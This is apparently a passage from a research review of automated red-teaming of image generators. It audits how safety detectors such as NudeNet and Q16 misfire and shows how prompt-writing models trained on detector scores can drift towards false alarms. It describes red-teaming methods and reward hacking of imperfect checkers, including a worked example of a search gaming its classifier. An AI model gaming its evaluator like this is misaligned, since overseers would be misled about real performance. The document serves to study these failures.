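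### The random-flip test

Because their detectors were imperfect, Mehrabi and colleagues tested how much detector errors affected their results. They randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the detectors' "safe" and "unsafe" labels and reran the methods on Stable Diffusion with the first seed set. Scoring still had the highest success rate each time, with 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% respectively, compared with 93.2% without flips. They concluded that their findings were robust to flaws in the detectors.

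There is a good case for this conclusion. A 20% flip rate is more than twice the false positive rate that *Safe Latent Diffusion* estimated for the same pair of detectors, and it also adds false negatives. The main claim, that scoring beats the other methods, is also comparative, so it could be true even if every success rate in the table is somewhat too high.

The obvious alternative is human review. Five methods, five generators, three seed sets and 1,000 iterations make 75,000 images, and at ten seconds each, a reviewer would spend about 200 hours looking at pictures that a search had picked for being disturbing. Mehrabi and colleagues do point out that anyone worried about the detectors can use human feedback instead.

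The trouble is that random flips could hardly have changed the ranking. Suppose the detectors flag a share $p$ of a method's images, and each label then flips with probability $e$. A flagged image keeps its flag with probability $1-e$, and an unflagged one gains a flag with probability $e$, so the new flag rate is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

For any $e$ below one half, the expected flag rate after the flips rises with $p$, so a method that had a higher flag rate than another before the flips still has a higher expected rate afterwards. The expected gap between them shrinks, to 60% of its original size when $e = 0.2$.

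The formula's predictions are also close to the reported numbers. The predictions below assume that the flips did not affect the search. Those for the baseline start from its three-seed average of 33.6%.

| Labels flipped | Scoring, predicted | Scoring, reported | Baseline, predicted | Baseline, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 87.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
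| 20% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 40.2% | 40.5% |

Mehrabi and colleagues don't say whether they calculated these success rates from the flipped labels or the original ones. The baseline's results suggest the flipped ones, because its success rate rises with the noise. The formula predicts this rise for any method with a rate below 50%, but it would be odd if the rates came from the original labels. If the rates do use the flipped labels, most of the fall from 93.2% to 77.6% comes from the label flipping itself, and the search worked about as well as before.

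These results call for caution because single runs vary a lot. As the noise increased, FIFO's success rate rose from 39.0% to 72.6% and then fell to 39.6%, a pattern that no simple formula will explain.

The scoring rule may have had extra protection from the flipped labels because it chooses examples by comparing probabilities, and the description mentions flipping only the labels. If the probabilities were unchanged, a harmless image with a flipped label would count as a success but would usually score too low to enter the list.

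Research on reinforcement learning had already shown that random errors of this kind are manageable. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studied rewards that flip with fixed probabilities and proved that a learner can still find the best strategy from a corrected reward, as long as it knows the two error rates and they sum to less than one. This takes more data. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$ when both rates equal $e$, which is about 2.8 for 20% flips. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) relies on the underlying fact that multiplying a reward by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves the best strategy unchanged. The flip formula changes $p$ in the same way.

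### Errors that depend on the picture

Real detectors have error rates that differ from one kind of picture to another, as audits since 2024 have documented. Let $h(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$'s images that are truly harmful, and let $R(x)$ and $F(x)$ be the detector's recall and false positive rate on the kind of picture that $x$ produces. The prompt's flag rate is then

$$q(x) = F(x) + \big(R(x) - F(x)\big)\,h(x)$$

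If $R$ and $F$ are the same for every prompt, the flag rate is again a constant plus a multiple of the true rate of harmful images, and the ranking holds whenever $R$ is larger than $F$. If they vary between prompts, the ranking may be wrong. Take a prompt whose images are harmful 80% of the time, on which the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its flag rate is 73%. A prompt for spiders produces no harmful images, but if the detector flags 90% of them anyway, a search guided by this detector would prefer the spider prompt to the harmful one.

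Injecting random flips can't expose such a problem, because the flips are added to the detectors' own errors. The 93.2% without flips already includes every harmless picture that Q16 or NudeNet wrongly flagged. The experiment compares the detectors with a noisier copy of themselves, so any tendency to flag spiders is present in both.

Experiments on language models show how different the two kinds of error can be. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve arithmetic problems and added errors to an otherwise perfect answer checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word, an error the model can learn to trigger.

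Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the model learned to write text resembling computer code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse like this even when false positives are very rare at the start, so measuring the error rate beforehand would give little warning.

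*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models and similarly argues that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. It also reports exceptions to the idea that random errors are harmless, including one model whose training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

These results don't transfer directly to *FLIRT*, which never retrains its prompt writer and changes only four examples. It optimizes less strongly than reinforcement learning does, so it might miss many of the detectors' errors. But the run with 39 or fewer different prompts shows that changing four examples is enough to narrow a search to very few prompts.

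*Safe Latent Diffusion* gave an early hint that Q16 and NudeNet's errors might cluster in this way. Besides the average, the paper estimates the share of images flagged for the worst of 25 prompts, which at the strongest setting was 60% on average. If each image had an independent 9% chance of a flag, the worst of 25 prompts with ten images each would have only about 30% flagged, so the flags were clustered on certain prompts. Some of those prompts may have kept producing harmful images despite the safety method, but if most flags at that setting were mistakes, as the researchers assumed, many of the mistakes must have clustered too.

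### The same detectors on both sides

*FLIRT* used Q16 and NudeNet both to provide the reward and to measure success, so its success rate could not show a drift towards harmless pictures that these classifiers wrongly flag.

Such a drift probably didn't happen on a large scale with ordinary Stable Diffusion. The seed prompts asked for nudity and gore, as do most of the sample prompts that Mehrabi and colleagues print, and the generator had little to stop it from complying. The results for the safest version of the generator are harder to interpret. On I2P, 9% of its images were flagged, and its developers thought most of those flags were wrong. The scoring rule reached 41.0% on this version, and FIFO 46.7%. The search may have found prompts strong enough to overcome the safety method or prompts that set off Q16, and the published numbers fit either explanation.

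Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on I2P, adopted a stricter check in *No Safe Dose*. They trained an image generator under seven conditions that differed in training set size and share of unsafe images, scored the output with four safety classifiers, and required the conditions to rank in the same order on all four. One of the classifiers was the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which *Safe Latent Diffusion* had rejected as a measuring tool because of its false positives. Replacing the classifier is a harder test than flipping its labels, since a different classifier may not share the same systematic errors. But Friedrich and colleagues also used a fixed set of prompts, so they did not test whether the classifiers remain reliable when a search optimizes prompts against them.

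*FLIRT* would have benefited from a small human check of its detectors. The burden on reviewers is a strong reason not to have people score every image during the search, but a much weaker reason not to have them check a sample afterwards. Labelling 200 randomly chosen flagged images would take about half an hour at ten seconds each, and would estimate the detectors' precision to within roughly six percentage points. Comparing labelled samples from the first and last iterations would show whether the share of false positives had grown during the search.

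## Audits of detector errors since 2024

Finding out which images a detector gets wrong requires a large set of images that people have checked by hand; random label flips can't show this. Since 2024, several groups have run the detectors on such sets. The error rates they report for the same detector often differ, largely because each group chose different images.

### Real images and generated ones

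Qu and colleagues built *UnsafeBench* to compare how well classifiers handle real-world and generated images. They searched LAION-5B for real-world images and Lexica for generated ones, using 158 keywords that cover 11 categories of harm, and collected 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labelled every image as safe, unsafe or "not applicable". A third labelled the images they disagreed on, and the majority label counted.

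*UnsafeBench* excludes images labeled "Not applicable", which mostly meant they were too blurry or garbled to judge. This removed 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the real ones, leaving 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe. An automated red-teaming search usually has no such filter, so the detector scores garbled images too, and those scores go into the reward. *UnsafeBench* therefore leaves out a good share of the images a detector would score in practice.

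The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Qu and colleagues describe this as moderate. Some of the detectors' "errors" are therefore images on which people also disagree.

Qu and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

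F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall gets 0.64. A useless detector that flagged every image in *UnsafeBench* would still get 0.57, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 40%.

These are the F1 scores on sexual content:

| Detector | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
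| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Three of the four classifiers do worse on generated images than on real ones. The exception is the multi-headed classifier, the only one trained on generated images, which suggests that the training data explain much of the difference. But generated images aren't harder in every category. Q16 scored lower on generated images than on real ones for violence (0.612 versus 0.693) but higher for shocking images (0.836 versus 0.630).

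Qu and colleagues also tested the rule from *Safe Latent Diffusion* that flags an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does. Its F1 was 0.665 across all categories except spam, which the pair does not cover. This is not far above the roughly 0.57 from flagging every image.

### Paintings and grids

To find out why detectors make errors on generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings and looked at a typical image from each group. Many of the generated images showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures. The detectors often labeled both kinds as safe.

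The researchers then tested the effects of painterly style and grid layout. They started with 40 realistic unsafe photographs that NudeNet, Q16 and the LAION detector had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to make six increasingly painterly versions of each photograph, and also rearranged each one into grids of three sizes. After they removed cases in which the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The detectors generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger and the grid larger.

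The experiment is small, and some decline was likely because the researchers kept only photographs that the detectors had classified correctly. Accuracy started at 100% and could only fall, and almost any heavy editing might have lowered it. Equally strong edits that kept the photographic look would have shown how much of the fall came from the painterly style. Still, the decline matches what the researchers saw in the generated images, so style probably matters.

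Audits also disagree about whether a painted nude is harmful, so the same flag can be correct in one audit and wrong in another. Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, so a detector that passed a painted nude was wrong by their standard. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) instead treats a flag on an artistic nude as a false positive. In its test on paintings from the WikiArt collection, three classifiers all flagged the same 81 artworks.

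Detector errors bias what a red-teaming search finds. If a detector flags photographic violence but misses painted violence, prompts for photographs earn more reward, and the final list of failures will contain few paintings even if the generator produces violent paintings just as readily.

### Random noise and chosen noise

*UnsafeBench* also tests how easily small changes to an image alter a classifier's answer. Qu and colleagues took images that each classifier had labelled correctly and changed every pixel value by at most 1% of its range. When the changes were random, all five classifiers still gave the right answer at least 99.9% of the time.

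The researchers then chose the changes to mislead the classifier, using its internal calculations as a guide. After a single step, NudeNet was right on 10.5% of the real images and 7.6% of the generated ones, compared with 49.7% and 31.3% for Q16. NudeNet had the lowest average accuracy of the seven open classifiers in the test. Qu and colleagues attribute this to NudeNet being trained from scratch, while the other detectors build on CLIP. But under one of the methods that took up to 100 steps, no detector was right more than 0.3% of the time.

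A prompt writer can't do this because it works with words, receives only a score, and can't control single pixels. But the test shows that resistance to random disturbance reveals little about resistance to directed disturbance. The changes were equally small in both cases and differed only in how the researchers chose them.

### A detector that misses half the nudes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about real and generated images in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*. Machine unlearning means altering a generator so that it can no longer produce a certain kind of picture. Because researchers often use NudeNet to check whether the alteration worked, Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet first.

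The audit used three sets of images: one from NudeNet's training and test data, one from LAION, and one generated for the audit with Stable Diffusion. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Its own data | 99.0 | 49.9 |
| NudeNet | LAION | 98.7 | 51.1 |
| NudeNet | Generated | 99.6 | 56.9 |
| Q16 | NudeNet's data | 69.2 | 38.7 |
| Q16 | LAION | 87.5 | 23.3 |
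| Q16 | Generated | 88.4 | 5.8 |

NudeNet did slightly better on generated images, the reverse of the result in *UnsafeBench*. The two tests differ in at least two ways. Qu and colleagues used NudeNet's whole-image classifier, while Liu and colleagues used its body-part detector and counted six exposed parts. Liu and colleagues also generated their images from short, plain prompts, such as one for a nude figure by a lake, each paired with a version that left out the nudity. The generated images in *UnsafeBench* came from Lexica, whose users were often trying to make something elaborate. NudeNet seems to cope with generated images as long as they are simple.

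Q16 found fewer than 6% of the generated nudes, so NudeNet does nearly all the work on nudity when researchers use the two together.

Liu and colleagues also picked 300 easily recognisable nudes from each source and checked NudeNet's output by hand. They counted an image as detected if NudeNet found at least one of the exposed parts. Even by that lenient standard, NudeNet missed 27% of the generated images and 42% of those from LAION.

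NudeNet's high precision figures depend on the mix of images tested. The reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a set in which half the images are nude, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.2% on generated images and between 0.5% and 0.7% on real ones. These rates are very low, but most of the harmless images were easy to recognise as harmless.

### Harmless pictures of people

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined only false positives. (NSFW, "not safe for work", describes content unsuitable for viewing in public, usually because it is sexual.) They tested the LAION detector, the Stable Diffusion safety checker and an older image-recognition network that sorts pictures into categories such as "porn", "sexy" and "neutral".

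The audit used two sets of pictures of people, each with over 11,000 images. MSCOCO is a research collection of everyday scenes, and Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) comes from a looser trawl of the web. A third set, of similar size, contained no people at all. The researchers treated every picture as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. These rates follow from the number of flags they reported:

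| Detector | No people | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 0.09% | 0.42% | 0.61% |
| LAION detector | 0.009% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The LAION detector flagged 1 of 11,685 pictures without people and 834 of 11,106 pictures in GCC. Someone who tested it only on landscapes and furniture would have found almost no errors.

Most of the increase came from pictures of women. In GCC, the LAION detector flagged 18.5% of the pictures that showed only women and 0.7% of those that showed only men. In MSCOCO, the rates were 5.1% and 0.8%. The women it flagged were mostly doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Many of the few men it flagged had features that people associate with femininity. The safety checker's rates differed much less, at 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men in GCC, and were almost the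 same in MSCOCO.

GCC's images come from the web, and Leu and colleagues mention that some had a sexual tone, so a few of these flags may have been justified. That could explain part of the 18.5%, but hardly a rate 28 times as high as the one for men.

All three detectors also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. The LAION detector's rates in GCC were 8.4% and 1.9%. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. They also looked at one characteristic at a time, so if the lighter-skinned group contained a larger share of women, the effect of gender would show up as an effect of skin tone.

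The results for age vary by detector, and the paper's text and table disagree about them. According to the table, the LAION detector flagged young adults most often, at 12.3%, compared with 1.2% for children and 0% for people over 64. The safety checker flagged children most often, at 9.1%. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues found the higher rate for children hard to explain. The safety checker's rate may be partly due to the stricter thresholds it applies to pictures resembling its child-related "special care" concepts.

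### What the detectors respond to

Leu and colleagues next looked at which parts of a picture caused the false alarms. For the two CLIP-based detectors, they used RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how much the score changes. If hiding a region lowers the score, that region probably contributed to the flag. The resulting map shows the important regions in red.

The LAION detector's maps centred on faces, particularly women's faces. In one picture, the map centred on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. The older network also responded to women's faces, as well as to hands and people eating. Pornography contains many pictures of women, so a detector can learn to associate women's faces with pornography even though nobody trained it to find faces.

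The safety checker wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. For doughnuts, the map centred on the hole. This is consistent with a detector that identifies shapes using only a list of sexual words. The other two detectors flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

These two kinds of mistake call for different checks. Using the safety checker as the reward and the LAION detector as the final measure would catch a search that had drifted towards images of doughnuts. It might well miss a drift towards women's faces, because both detectors respond to them, even if the safety checker responds less strongly.

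### Newer generators

*UnsafeBench*'s generated images come mostly from early versions of Stable Diffusion. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on the output of ten generators, including recent ones. People checked 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful images. The last column below shows the precision calculated for each classifier if only 1% of the images were harmful, which is roughly the rate OpenAI reports for its product under hostile prompts.

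| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 6% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Microsoft's Azure image moderation | 21.4% | 0.12% | 64% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 4.0% | 0.30% | 12% |

On the test set, where nearly half the images were harmful, 85% of Q16's flags would be correct, but if only 1% were harmful, 15 out of 16 flags would be wrong. Azure misses almost four in five harmful images, yet it would be the best of the four at guiding a search to real failures because it raises so few false alarms. The low recall is partly because the test includes several kinds of harm that some of these classifiers don't cover.

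The false positive rates may underestimate how often the classifiers would flag harmless images during automated red teaming. Jin and colleagues generated the harmless images from prompts selected by a harmfulness score, and had people confirm the results. A red-teaming search produces many more borderline images.

Human annotators relabeled the I2P prompts, marking 36% as safe or irrelevant and another 35% as copyright problems, a category absent from the original labels. This doesn't overturn the results of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which selected prompts for the images they produced rather than for their wording. But it suggests that many I2P images are harmless, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

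Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, ran a smaller check before choosing a classifier for their own study. Two people labelled 400 randomly chosen generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion safety checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, the multi-headed classifier on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%. The annotators themselves agreed well, with a kappa of 0.786. (This was Cohen's kappa, the version for two people.)

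Agreement rates don't separate misses from false alarms, so these figures can't show which error each classifier makes more often. The safety checker detects only nudity, while the study also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, so many of the checker's disagreements were probably misses.

The choice of classifier affected which generators looked safe. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the moderation service flagged 28% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a smaller share than for any of the five newer multimodal generators in the study. The multi-headed classifier flagged 38% of Stable Diffusion's images but only 31% of those from Janus, one of the five. The two generators would not have switched order if errors were equally common on every generator's images. Leng and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent, which is true on average.

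### NudeNet and the models that forget nudity

Research on unlearning has become a demanding test of NudeNet. If unlearning has removed a generator's ability to produce nudity, every output that NudeNet flags is a false positive.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered false positives from NudeNet when testing *VisualErase*, their method for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion. They took a version of the generator that had unlearned nudity and attacked it with prompts meant to bring nudity back. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases (31%), but on a stricter check none of them showed recognisable explicit anatomy. NudeNet had flagged blurred areas that resembled censorship, men's bare chests, clothed people, abstract textures, suits of armour and puppets.

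This result warrants caution because the researchers were judging their own method, and the change of measure helped it a good deal. By NudeNet's count, three rival methods resisted the same attack better. The researchers' stricter check combines LlavaGuard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's score. On 83 hand-labelled pictures, it found 15 of the 19 explicit ones and raised no false alarms, but the researchers had set its thresholds on the same pictures.

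Even so, most of the 36 flags were probably wrong. If the check misses about one explicit picture in five, and just three of the 36 had been explicit, the chance of it missing all three would be about 1%. This reasoning fails only if the attacked generator produces explicit pictures that the check is especially bad at recognising.

Others have responded by raising NudeNet's threshold. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets it at 0.8 because lower values produce false positives, whereas Xiang and colleagues used 0.45 for their comparison. A higher threshold reduces false positives, but it also causes NudeNet, which already misses many nudes, to miss more.

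The list of labels makes an even bigger difference. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for steering image generators, still uses the "either Q16 or NudeNet" rule and counts nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. Under this rule, a picture of someone waving in a sleeveless shirt can count as inappropriate. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) counts only exposed buttocks, female breasts and female genitalia.

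*ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's detections on I2P by body part, so readers can apply each rule to the same pictures. The table compares a generator before and after UCE, an editing method meant to remove nudity.

| Exposed parts counted | Original generator | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1,042 | 646 |
| Six, without feet, armpits and belly | 331 | 358 |
| Buttocks, female breasts and genitalia | 302 | 335 |
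| Genitalia of either sex | 3 | 22 |

UCE appears to cut nudity by 38% when nine NudeNet labels are counted, but to increase it by 11% when only three are. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 711 of the original 1,042 detections. UCE cut armpit detections from 485 to 104, while detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303. NudeNet may have labelled all of those armpits correctly. The error is calling the total "nudity", but a search that used the total as its reward would be affected just as it would by a false positive.

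*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) includes a test in which NudeNet both guides the unlearning and measures the result. For one method, the number of images NudeNet flagged fell from 227 to 18 out of 4,000. The generator may produce less nudity, or it may now produce the kind of nudity NudeNet misses, and NudeNet can't distinguish the two. The paper therefore presents these figures as a side test and uses a different detector for its main results.

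### Why a search can repeat these errors

NudeNet wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the harmless pictures that Liu and colleagues generated and, if the stricter check is right, 31% of the cases in the *VisualErase* test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since each case in the second test combined several outputs and the thresholds may have differed, but that can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. A detector's false positive rate varies from one test to another, so a rate measured once can't simply be subtracted from later results.

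The audits also show that the classifiers' errors depend on what is in the picture. An automated search can prompt for most of the content that triggers them, such as women's faces, doughnuts or suits of armour, so it can reproduce the errors.

Suppose a search uses the LAION detector as its reward, generates five images per prompt and counts a success if the detector flags any of them. If the rates from GCC carried over to generated images and the five images were independent, a harmless prompt for a picture of a woman would succeed 64% of the time, and one for a man 3%. Even with access only to the detector's scores, the prompt writer would soon have mostly prompts for pictures of women among its examples and would write more like them.

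None of these audits involved a search, so they show that a search could exploit false alarms but not how often this happens. The frequency probably depends on the target generator. When a generator readily produces explicit pictures, those tend to score highest, and a search has little to gain from false alarms. If the generator is well protected, real failures are rare and hard to find, but a search can still easily produce harmless pictures that the detector flags, such as one of a woman eating lunch.

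## Training prompt writers on detector scores, 2024–2025

*FLIRT* changes only the four examples its language model sees, so an example that Q16 scores too high stays until a higher-scoring one replaces it. From 2024, several groups trained the prompt writer itself on detector scores. A detector's mistakes can then change the model's weights and affect every prompt it writes afterwards.

Training can use a detector's output as a numerical reward, as a label for which of two outputs is better, or as a rule for which examples to keep.

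### The score as a reward

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used a classifier's score directly as a reward. Most of their experiments test chatbots, but one tests the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, sees a few harmless example prompts and writes a new one. Stable Diffusion makes an image from the new prompt, and a public classifier from the developer Falconsai scores how likely the image is to be "not safe for work".

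The prompt writer then learns from these scores by reinforcement learning. The standard form of this training, which goes back to Perez and colleagues, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's score, $\pi$ is the prompt writer, $\pi_0$ is the prompt writer before training, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The best prompt writer under this objective gives each prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $R(x)$ is the prompt's average score.

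The chatbot experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.001. With that value, if one prompt's average score were 0.01 higher than another's, training would eventually multiply the first prompt's probability relative to the second's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before that point, but the penalty does little to keep the model away from a prompt that scores well by mistake.

Hong and colleagues added a bonus for randomness and another for novelty, which rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. They generated 10,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion with each method. The prompt writer trained with the bonuses succeeded about as often as the one trained with plain reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. The success rates come from a classifier, and the paper reports no human check of the images.

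The researchers worried that the prompt writer might overfit to its classifier, but they tested this only for text. The reward classifier's scores correlated closely with those of two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92). The researchers also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each method and concluded the two sets of labels were very similar.

By the paper's own counts, the reward classifier called 44.5% of the replies toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on only about 53% of those. The paper reports 71% precision and 94% recall, but these figures fit the replies labelled harmless, not the toxic ones. A narrow definition of toxicity can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4 was told to count anything that could make anyone uncomfortable.

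The search found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2, a chatbot trained to avoid such replies, but some of these classifications seem to be errors. In the printed examples, nearly all the replies are polite, if absurd, corrections. One, with a toxicity score of 0.987, explains that "cats are not capable of being friends with humans". Another, which denies that a Chinese cook could have done anything important in life, is arguably demeaning. If this run was as long as those on other chatbots, the 196 prompts are about 0.5% of its total, and false positives alone could easily produce that many.

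Sixteen people also tried to provoke Llama 2 for five minutes each, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automated red teaming is strong. But the people were trying to get toxic replies, whereas the prompt writer was trained to get high scores, which was easier, judging by the published evidence.

### A rule for keeping examples

The detectors in *ART* determine which examples its models learn from. Its developers chose 81 keywords for seven kinds of harm and collected 1,000 prompts for each from Lexica. They dropped every prompt that any of three text detectors flagged. They then kept an image if at least one of three image detectors (Q16, the Falconsai classifier and another classifier for "not safe for work" images) flagged it. This left 8,183 different prompts, from which other language models produced about 30,000 training examples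 for each of *ART*'s two models.

Under this rule, a picture that one detector barely flags counts as much as one that all three flag with near certainty. Nobody checked the examples by hand, which the developers list as a limitation.

Q16 seems to have influenced the result. In the final test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it flagged about 21% of the images from *ART*'s prompts, compared with 1% of those from ordinary photo captions. The Falconsai classifier, which had also helped to choose the examples, flagged under 2% of *ART*'s images. The developers note that violence and illegal activity were the easiest categories, because the images contained guns, wars and ruins. Q16 could easily classify a picture of a ruined city as morally negative even if the picture is not harmful to look at.

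### Preferences between two prompts

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents RPG-RT, a system that turns a detector's verdicts into comparisons between prompts. The language model Vicuna rewrites each of 95 I2P prompts 30 times. The target generator either refuses a rewrite or produces an image, which NudeNet checks for five exposed body parts. RPG-RT ranks a rewrite whose image is flagged above one that was refused or one whose image was not flagged.

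The system then trains Vicuna with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs without needing a numerical reward. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, compared with the starting model. The system repeats the cycle of rewriting, checking and training ten times.

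NudeNet can rank two images only when it flags one and not the other. If 10 of 30 rewrites produce flagged images, it can rank 200 of the 435 possible pairs. A second model ranks the remaining 235 by giving each image a nudity score and adding twice the image's similarity to pictures that an unprotected generator made from the original prompt.

This scoring model is trained to recognise nudity from NudeNet's labels. Cao and colleagues report that it ranks images well, with an F1 of 0.91, but they also used NudeNet's labels to test it. The F1 therefore measures how closely the model reproduces those labels, including any consistent mistakes.

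The similarity term should limit exploitation, because a picture scores well only if it also resembles what the original prompt asked for. But raising the term's weight reduced the share of images that NudeNet flagged. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its safety checker, that share was 78% with a weight of 1, 43% with a weight of 2 and 23% with a weight of 3. At lower weights, the search may have found more real nudity or more images that fool NudeNet, and people would have to look at the images to tell which.

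RPG-RT uses other detectors for other harms, and one is plainly the wrong choice. To detect "discrimination", Cao and colleagues ran an algorithm that estimates skin colour and counted faces with darker skin tones as unsafe. A picture of a Black doctor at work would count as a success. Even a perfect estimate of skin colour does not show whether an image is discriminatory.

### The verdict as feedback in words

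*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FGPI, a system that uses detectors both to train a vision-language model and to guide its search for prompts. During training, the detectors label prompts and images as successes or failures, and the model learns from more than 6,000 conversations about turning failures into successes. During the search, the model's weights stay fixed. It receives its last prompt, the resulting image and the detectors' results, then explains what to change and writes a new prompt.

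FGPI counts an image as unsafe if any of five detectors flags it: Q16, a retrained version of Q16, the Falconsai classifier, the multi-headed classifier and the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Its seed prompts come from *ART*, which used three detectors to select prompts that produced flagged images. Two of those three, Q16 and the Falconsai classifier, are also among FGPI's five. Without any rewriting, the seed prompts succeeded 30% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

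After ten rounds, the success rate was close to 100% on five generators. Much of this rise could come from repetition alone, because each prompt is retried until an attempt succeeds. In an experiment that Xu and colleagues started without seed prompts, the model's first attempts succeeded 38.2% of the time. The last column of this table shows what the success rate would be if every retry were an independent attempt with the same 38.2% chance.

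| Rounds of rewriting | Reported success | New attempts at 38.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 94.4% |

The rewriting does no better than starting over each time would. This comparison slightly understates FGPI's benefit, because some categories are harder and new attempts would also fail more often there. Still, the rising curve is weak evidence that the model learns from the feedback.

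Retrying also increases false positives. The ordinary photo captions in *ART*'s baseline succeeded 6.5% of the time. If each of ten retries had the same chance, about 52% of such captions would eventually count as successes.

### How training multiplies an error

An invented example shows why training a prompt writer on a detector's scores is riskier than measuring with the same detector. The prompt writer has two families of prompts. Family A produces harmful images 5% of the time. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless images, so it flags 4.95% of A's images in total. Family B never produces a harmful image, but the detector flags 40% of its images, perhaps because they show suits of armour, which NudeNet has mistaken for nudity.

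At the start, 99% of the prompts come from A. After each round, each family's share grows in proportion to its reward. If family $k$ has share $p_k$ and average reward $r_k$, its next share is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, r_k}{\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j\, r_j$$

The ratio of B to A therefore grows by a factor of $0.40/0.0495$, or about 8, in every round.

| Round | Share of B | Classifier-measured success | True success | Precision |
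|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 75% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 49% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 18.9% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 2% |

After three rounds, the success rate measured by the detector has risen from about 5% to 34%, while the true rate has fallen from 5% to under 1%. An audit before training would have found nothing alarming, because the detector's false positive rate on the starting mix is only 1.4%. The unchanged detector has a false positive rate of 34% on the mix after three rounds.

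The measured rate can't fall under this rule. A line of algebra gives the change in average reward from one round to the next:

$$\bar r' - \bar r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\bar r} \ge 0$$

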